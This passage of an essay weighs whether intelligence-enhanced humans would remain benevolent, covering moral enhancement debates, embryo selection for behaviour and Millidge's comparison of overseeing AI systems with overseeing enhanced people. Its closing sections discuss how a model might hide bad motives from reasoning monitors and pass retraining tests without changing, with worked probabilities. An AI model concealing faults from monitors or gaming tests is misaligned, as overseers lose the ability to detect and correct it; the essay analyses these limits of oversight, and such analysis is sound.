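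Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is more confident. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that most people, including many we consider evil, would create a good future if they had everything they wanted and plenty of time to become wiser. Habryka says this does not depend on moral realism. He argues that most animals and AI systems would end up wanting something very different, and people might differ a lot as well, but nearly all people love someone, enjoy company and share a sense of beauty. On this view, dictators do many terrible things to stay in power, and would have no reason to continue once they were secure.

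Habryka's critics gave several reasons for doubt. Some people enjoy frightening others and might want to keep doing it. A religious zealot might think that a just world must include people in hell, and still think so after losing their faith. Someone obsessed with hatred for one man might realise that reflection could weaken the hatred, and make sure this didn't happen.

Another objection is that a powerful person might never reflect on their values. Habryka replied that anyone ambitious would want to become more intelligent, and would have centuries to do it. But a person can learn a lot about the world without reconsidering what they want. One critic added that someone who wanted to achieve their present aims would have good reason to lock them in. This is Omohundro's argument again, and it means that the hope for goal preservation partly conflicts with the hope for convergence, because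 people who are better at protecting their values are less likely to reason their way to shared ones.

Habryka's conclusion is also about whether the future would be good overall. He accepts that a vengeful ruler might torture thousands of enemies on Earth forever, but expects the flourishing of everyone else to outweigh this. Even if it does, that ruler would lack ordinary concern for other people.

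### Whether the powerful would share

In a separate comment, Habryka suggests that whoever gained this much power would have reasons to share it with the people who could have been chosen instead. Suppose a hundred candidates for radical enhancement are equally likely to be picked, and the winner will control everything. Each candidate values resources in proportion to the square root of the amount, so the first million matters more than the second. If having everything is worth 1, a guaranteed hundredth is worth √0.01, or 0.1, to each candidate, while a one-in-a-hundred chance of having everything is worth only 0.01, so all hundred should agree in advance to share.

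Once the choice has been made, however, keeping everything is worth 1 to the winner and honoring the bargain is worth 0.1, so a selfish winner whom nobody could punish would break it. Habryka thinks that repeated bargains like this one over human history have given us deep instincts for fairness, which have a decent chance of growing into real care for others. Habryka also believes that most people in past societies chose to live happily and look after their families, and that much of the harm they did came from scarcity.

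This hope depends on the instinct for fairness outlasting the reasons for it, though not on the existence of moral truths. The bargain covers only people who had some chance of winning, so only the instinct would protect a child in a poor country, who never had one. The claim about scarcity is also doubtful. Critics of Habryka's essay point out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal as the limits on their power disappeared and they had less to fear and more of everything.

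### Values outside familiar conditions

Wei Dai has a different worry, that even people with excellent values may be decent only in the conditions they are used to. Human moral feelings developed among people of similar ability, in small groups, with few choices and a lot of time to get used to new ones. Dai compares people to machine-learning systems, which often work well on examples like those they learned from and fail on unfamiliar ones.

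Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this kind of failure with a well-known story that is probably a legend. The army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest, and it did very well until it was tested on new pictures. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine. Human kindness may have a similar flaw. If we feel sympathy for things that have faces and cry, we will usually feel it for things that can suffer. But someone who could create new kinds of mind might feel no sympathy for one that suffered without showing it, and might care a great deal about a cheerful animation that had no feelings.

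Extreme intelligence could make the problem worse, because it would create strange situations faster than anyone could get used to them. A person might have to decide whether deleting a copy of themselves is murder, or whether they may design a child who loves to work. They might answer confidently and be wrong by standards they would have accepted after a century of thought. Clever arguments are also a risk, because people already talk themselves into cruel ideologies, and a mind a thousand times better at arguing could build a far more convincing case for one.

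Wei Dai suspects that competition is largely what has kept human thinking sane. Societies that reasoned badly became poorer or lost wars, and others copied the habits of those that did better. An enhanced person with no rivals could hold a false and harmful belief indefinitely.

Wei Dai has guessed that failures of this kind, such as people adopting bad ideas and then locking them in, could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value, even if AI did only what its owners wanted. In the same exchange, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed a loss of about a fifth. Even the lower guess implies a serious risk from well-meaning people.

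## Choosing, raising and checking enhanced people

Enhanced people would not necessarily keep caring about everyone else. Whoever enhances them could try to improve the odds by choosing people who are already kind, making people kinder as well as more intelligent, or watching the first enhanced people closely and correcting mistakes.

### Why greater intelligence might call for better morals

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising intelligence without improving people's morals would make a catastrophe more likely. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five steps of their argument before attacking them. In brief:

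1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people. More intelligent scientists would speed this up.
3. Among billions of people, a few will want to do such harm unless nearly everyone becomes morally better.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals that much, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
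5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and faster progress is worse, until someone finds a way.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu defend the first step with the example of a driver. Anyone with a car could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. Harris replies that rescuers can save many people quickly. In 2009, for example, a passenger overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu answer that a rescuer has to be in the right place when a threat appears, whereas a killer can choose the time and place. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place and falls if someone removes one.

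Persson and Savulescu are right about people acting alone. Harris's other examples, such as vaccination, mostly involve large organisations, which can do good on a huge scale but take years. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it took a worldwide programme ten years. Someone who released a modified strain in the main airports might kill as many people in far less time.

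The second and third steps work together. If a share *p* of people would use a weapon of mass destruction, and *N* people are able to, then:

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If one person in a million would do it and a thousand people know how, the chance that at least one of them would do it is 0.1 per cent. If a million people know how, the chance is 63 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent would mean making people who would do it a hundred times rarer.

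Benson-Tilsen describes a similar worry in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be a disaster, but would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control.

Harris objects that incompetence is a danger as well as malice. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that an incompetent person could cause a catastrophe, and greater intelligence should make that less likely. An essay in Slate accepts this but doubts that intelligence would reduce malice much. Some people who want to rid the Earth of humans start from accurate facts about environmental damage, so correcting false beliefs would not stop them. Enhancement would then make accidental catastrophes less likely and deliberate ones more likely, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

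### Moral enhancement and freedom

As a remedy, Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they concluded that if a safe and effective method existed, it should be compulsory. That follows from their argument, because the few people who want to kill millions are the least likely to volunteer.

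Harris thinks this would destroy the freedom to behave badly, which he values more than safety. In *Paradise Lost*, Milton's God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and Harris takes this to mean that good behaviour is a virtue only in someone who could have behaved badly. Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that causes them to act well more often leaves them free. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment can fully control them. Either way, a treated person would be like someone who is naturally kind, and few would say that kind people are less free than cruel ones.

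This is a good answer about free will, but it does not address the freedom to refuse treatment. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) go further and defend an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. They argue that it would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it would take away. But whoever programmed the machine would decide what counted as atrocious.

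Harris also doubts that any treatment could be precise enough to remove harmful feelings without weakening good ones. Anger can lead to violence, but someone who felt no anger at a torturer would be missing part of morality. A treatment for racism might also weaken family ties. Persson and Savulescu say they would welcome weaker family ties where these lead to favouritism. Weakening those ties in enhanced people could backfire, since love for unenhanced parents and cousins may be one of the main things protecting the unenhanced. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, accepts that altering emotions could sometimes restrict a valuable freedom or make people morally worse, but concludes only that some such treatments would be wrong.

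### What can make people kinder now

*Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (Niazi, 2026) reviews attempts to increase empathy. Most of the effects are small to moderate, and many soon fade. The hormone oxytocin, taken as a nasal spray, raises empathy by about 0.24 SD, or less after correcting for unpublished failures. Magnetic stimulation of the brain raises it by about 0.2 SD. Mindfulness courses of more than 24 hours raise it by 0.37 SD, and training programmes for doctors and nurses also reliably improve it. This supports Harris's view that upbringing and education are the only proven methods of moral enhancement.

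If people's concern for others followed a normal curve, even a small shift could matter at the extreme. Suppose the one person in a million who would commit mass murder is the person with the least concern. A permanent rise of 0.24 SD in everyone would make such people about three times rarer, and the 63 per cent chance of an attack would fall to 26 per cent. But oxytocin's effect is temporary, and it can make people kinder to their own group but more defensive towards outsiders. Enhanced people might well see the unenhanced as outsiders, so the treatment could make them more defensive towards the people who most need their kindness.

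Brain stimulation has not done better. A review reported by NC State (2017) found no evidence that electrodes deep in the brain affect moral behaviour. Some gentler methods seem to make people more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to judge an act by its total benefits, but one of the reviewers questioned whether that makes them more moral.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) raises the practical problem that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu believe, the people who design and run a moral enhancement programme would be flawed too.

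In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton points out that moral enhancement needs a great deal of new science, which more intelligent scientists would produce sooner. Delaying cognitive enhancement could therefore delay moral enhancement too. Fenton adds that Persson and Savulescu undervalue science by assuming that it can only slightly improve lives that are already good, when many people live with disease or failing crops. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never wanted to stop cognitive enhancement and that researchers should pursue both kinds. They admit that moral enhancement may arrive too late.

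Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), suggest initially limiting cognitive enhancement to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had a safe and effective method, anyone else who wanted to become more intelligent would have to undergo moral enhancement first. This might work with a drug or an implant, but it fits embryo selection badly because the first enhanced researchers would take more than twenty years to grow up and an embryo cannot consent.

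### Enhancing a few people or anyone who wants it

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that they would rely on visibly altruistic people, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution, rather than try to improve people's morals.

Screening adults could help a lot. Suppose one person in a hundred is callous, and an examination of past conduct rejects 80 per cent of callous people and 20 per cent of everyone else. Only about 0.25 per cent of those who pass would be callous. The chance that a team of ten included a callous person would then fall from about 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. But anyone who wanted to join would have a reason to behave kindly beforehand, so examiners would have to look for help that required sacrifice and that people gave to strangers before they had heard of the programme. With embryos, examiners could assess only the parents.

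Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to be open to everyone, and thinks it largely should be. Parents already use embryo screening to avoid disease, so the public has a strong claim to the technology, and reserving it for a chosen few would cause justified conflict. Benson-Tilsen also thinks restricting it would probably fail. Anyone defending open access has to show that enhancement would be safe even though some of its users are selfish or cruel.

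Open access could also keep enhanced people from becoming a separate group. Benson-Tilsen, in the discussion under *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, predicts a continuum, because the methods would improve gradually, parents would want different amounts of enhancement, and genes only partly determine the result. The overlap between enhanced and unenhanced people depends on the size of the gain. If selection adds 7 IQ points, a randomly chosen unenhanced person would be more intelligent than a randomly chosen enhanced one 37 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 8 per cent with a gain of 30 points and to under 1 per cent with 50. The continuum would therefore depend on many people choosing intermediate amounts of enhancement.

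Yudkowsky and Soares want a few enhanced researchers to solve one problem, whereas Benson-Tilsen describes what happens once clinics can sell the technology. A government might be able to limit enhancement to a chosen few for some years, but the methods would probably spread, so choosing the first people carefully would give the kind ones little more than a head start.

### Dealing with a dangerous minority

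Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10 per cent of enhanced people turned out to be sociopaths with IQs of 300 who were plotting to take over. Execution, life imprisonment and brainwashing all seem dystopian.

A commenter on kh's essay answers that it would be fine if 1 per cent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, but that 10 per cent is rather high. The commenter also says that even a psychopath would want to survive advanced AI, and so would have a reason to cooperate. The commenter would happily hand over the future to about ten clones of themselves, enhanced by 2 to 4 standard deviations, each with different genetic edits so that the clones did not all share the same fault.

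Whether the majority could restrain a minority depends on the kind of harm. A coup needs many helpers, any of whom might report it, and a fraud leaves victims who complain, so ninety-nine decent people have a large advantage over one equally able person who attempts either. But one person might release an engineered virus before anyone noticed, and the ninety-nine would then have to find a cure. They would be safer if they controlled the materials needed to make such a virus.

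Open access to enhancement would increase the number of dangerous people, but also the number of people able to stop them. A small team would have fewer of both, and a single member could do great damage by secretly altering the machine the team was building. The team would need rules that prevent anyone from working unchecked, but the supplement gives no design for an institution with such rules.

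### Selecting embryos for better behaviour

Parents who select an embryo for intelligence could also select against antisocial behaviour, but the genetic scores that predict it are weak. *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* (2025) tests a score for externalising, a tendency towards rule-breaking, aggression and impulsiveness. The score explained between 0.1 and 2.3 per cent of the variance in conduct problems, attention-deficit symptoms and callous traits, with an average of 1.4 per cent for conduct problems. Nearly all of that came from the children's own genes, so the score should also work between siblings. *Externalizing as a common genetic influence* reports 1 to 3 per cent for scores that predict externalising and impulsivity. The best score in *Genetic association study of childhood aggression across raters, instruments, and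 age* explained 0.44 per cent of the variance in aggression among seven-year-olds.

Using a polygenic score that explains 1.4 per cent of the variance in conduct problems, choosing the best of ten embryos would reduce those problems by about 0.13 SD. The child's chance of being among today's worst 1 per cent would fall to 0.7 per cent, but the parents would be unable to select for any other trait as well.

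Laboratory methods that allowed 10 SD of raw selection could do much more. If the scores for intelligence and conduct problems are uncorrelated, a laboratory could apply about 7 SD to each. Assuming the scores still worked so far outside the normal range, the gain in intelligence would be about 35 IQ points, compared with 50 from selecting for intelligence alone, and only one child in 1,300 would have conduct problems as bad as today's worst 1 per cent.

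Even then, the laboratory would be selecting against bad conduct rather than for concern for others. A patient, calculating person with no conscience may never get into trouble at school. Geneticists also have no accepted test of wisdom they could use to build a score.

Many people would use such a score if they had it. In August 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a survey by Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*. They divided 1,467 American adults into two groups. One group said whether they would test embryos for four attributes, and the other received the test results for pairs of embryos and chose between them. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *People say they would not want to test embryos* gives the results:

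| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in the chance of choosing an embryo with raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Poor vision | 55% | 19 points |

People were less willing to test for antisocial behaviour than for heart disease, but once they had the information, they avoided the two almost equally. A similar study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern. The choices were hypothetical, and the questions presented all predictions in the same clear format, although real scores for behaviour are much weaker. The survey questions were also about avoiding bad outcomes, so the results don't show that parents would give up IQ points to have an unusually kind child.

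### Lewis's objection

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. A generation that could design its descendants would rule all later ones, and a few planners within it would make the decisions. Carlsmith considers much of the book philosophically sloppy but takes this worry seriously. Even if everyone alive voted on the values of the future, they would be far outnumbered by the people who had to live with the result.

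Lewis thought good teachers pass on to children the moral standards they themselves obey, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. His "conditioners" would stand outside morality and choose what their descendants valued, as a poultry-keeper breeds birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, but his contrast between teachers and conditioners doesn't entirely depend on it, since parents who don't believe in one can still hold themselves to the standards they teach.

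This gives a useful test for selecting on character. Parents who value kindness and want their child to share it are like the old birds. A government that bred enhanced people to be devoted to the unenhanced would be much more like the poultry-keeper, because it would be shaping them for its own benefit. The enhanced people might reasonably resent this if they discovered it.

At present the objection applies more to what people hope to do than to what they can do. A score that explains 1.4 per cent of the variance gives parents much less power over a child than choosing a school does. Parents can't completely control a child through upbringing either. Millidge points out that children often recognise propaganda and learn the opposite of what they are told. This resistance makes it harder to guarantee that enhanced children will be kind, but it also protects them from Lewis's conditioners.

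### Checking people and checking machines

Millidge's main argument is that overseers could do far more with an AI system than with an enhanced person:

| Task | AI system | Enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect thoughts | Read written reasoning or decode internal activity, unnoticed | Brain scans are crude, and the person notices them |
| Control experience | Choose the training data or use a simulated world | School and home have only partial influence |
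| Correct motives | Retrain the system or edit it directly | Persuade, treat, reward or punish |
| Undo a mistake | Restore an earlier saved version | Impossible |
| Repeat a success | Copy it exactly | Even clones would differ |

Millidge concludes that if people cannot align machines with all these tools, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

Developers in late 2026 have all of these tools, but they cannot use them to prove that a leading model has good motives. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning finds only what the model writes down. Restoring an earlier version helps only if someone notices the fault in time and every copy is still under the developer's control. Copying a model exactly also copies any fault the tests missed.

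Retraining has a similar weakness. As Millidge acknowledges, a model may pass a test because the fault has gone or because the model has hidden it. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model with bad motives, and a test catches 90 per cent of those and passes every good one. If developers retrain until a model passes, there is still a 9 per cent chance that its motives are bad. If nine runs in ten produce bad motives, the chance is 47 per cent. It would be higher if repeated training taught models to pass the test without improving their motives.

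Millidge's conclusion doesn't follow from this arithmetic, because the result depends on how often minds turn out badly in the first place as well as on the quality of the tools. Nobody knows that rate for very capable machines, but for ordinary people it is low enough that societies manage with rather poor tools. Enhanced people would start near the human rate if their brains and upbringing were similar to ours, so they might need less correction than a machine. The tools give AI a real advantage, but they don't show that it is safer overall.

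People also know a lot about one another without reading minds. kh argues that voters and politicians would have much better intuitions about millions of human Einsteins than about a population of AIs. Parents and teachers would watch an enhanced child for years, starting when the child was too young to deceive them well. What they learned would become less reliable as the child's abilities moved further from anything adults had seen.

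The law provides further checks. Plotting to seize power is already a crime, so Millidge's sociopaths could be tried for it. Employers could also keep people with a record of cruelty away from dangerous work. Police can arrest an enhanced person, who has only one body. But Benson-Tilsen warns that society might find it harder to punish people much cleverer than its officials, so courts and police would probably need enhanced people of their own.

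The law would also limit what overseers could do. An adult could agree to close monitoring in return for a sensitive job, as some officials accept security checks now, but a child could not give that consent. It would be unjust to watch someone for life because of a choice their parents made. Courts generally punish people for what they do, so a callous person who had broken no law would stay free.

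Going slowly would give overseers time to learn from the first children, as Millidge accepts, but they would need many children to detect a rise in callousness. Suppose enhancement doubled the share of callous people from 1 to 2 per cent. Among a hundred enhanced children, overseers would expect two callous ones instead of one, but they would find two or more about a quarter of the time even if enhancement had no effect. Among a thousand, they would expect twenty instead of ten, and they would rarely find that many by chance. But a programme that large would already have produced about ten extra callous people.
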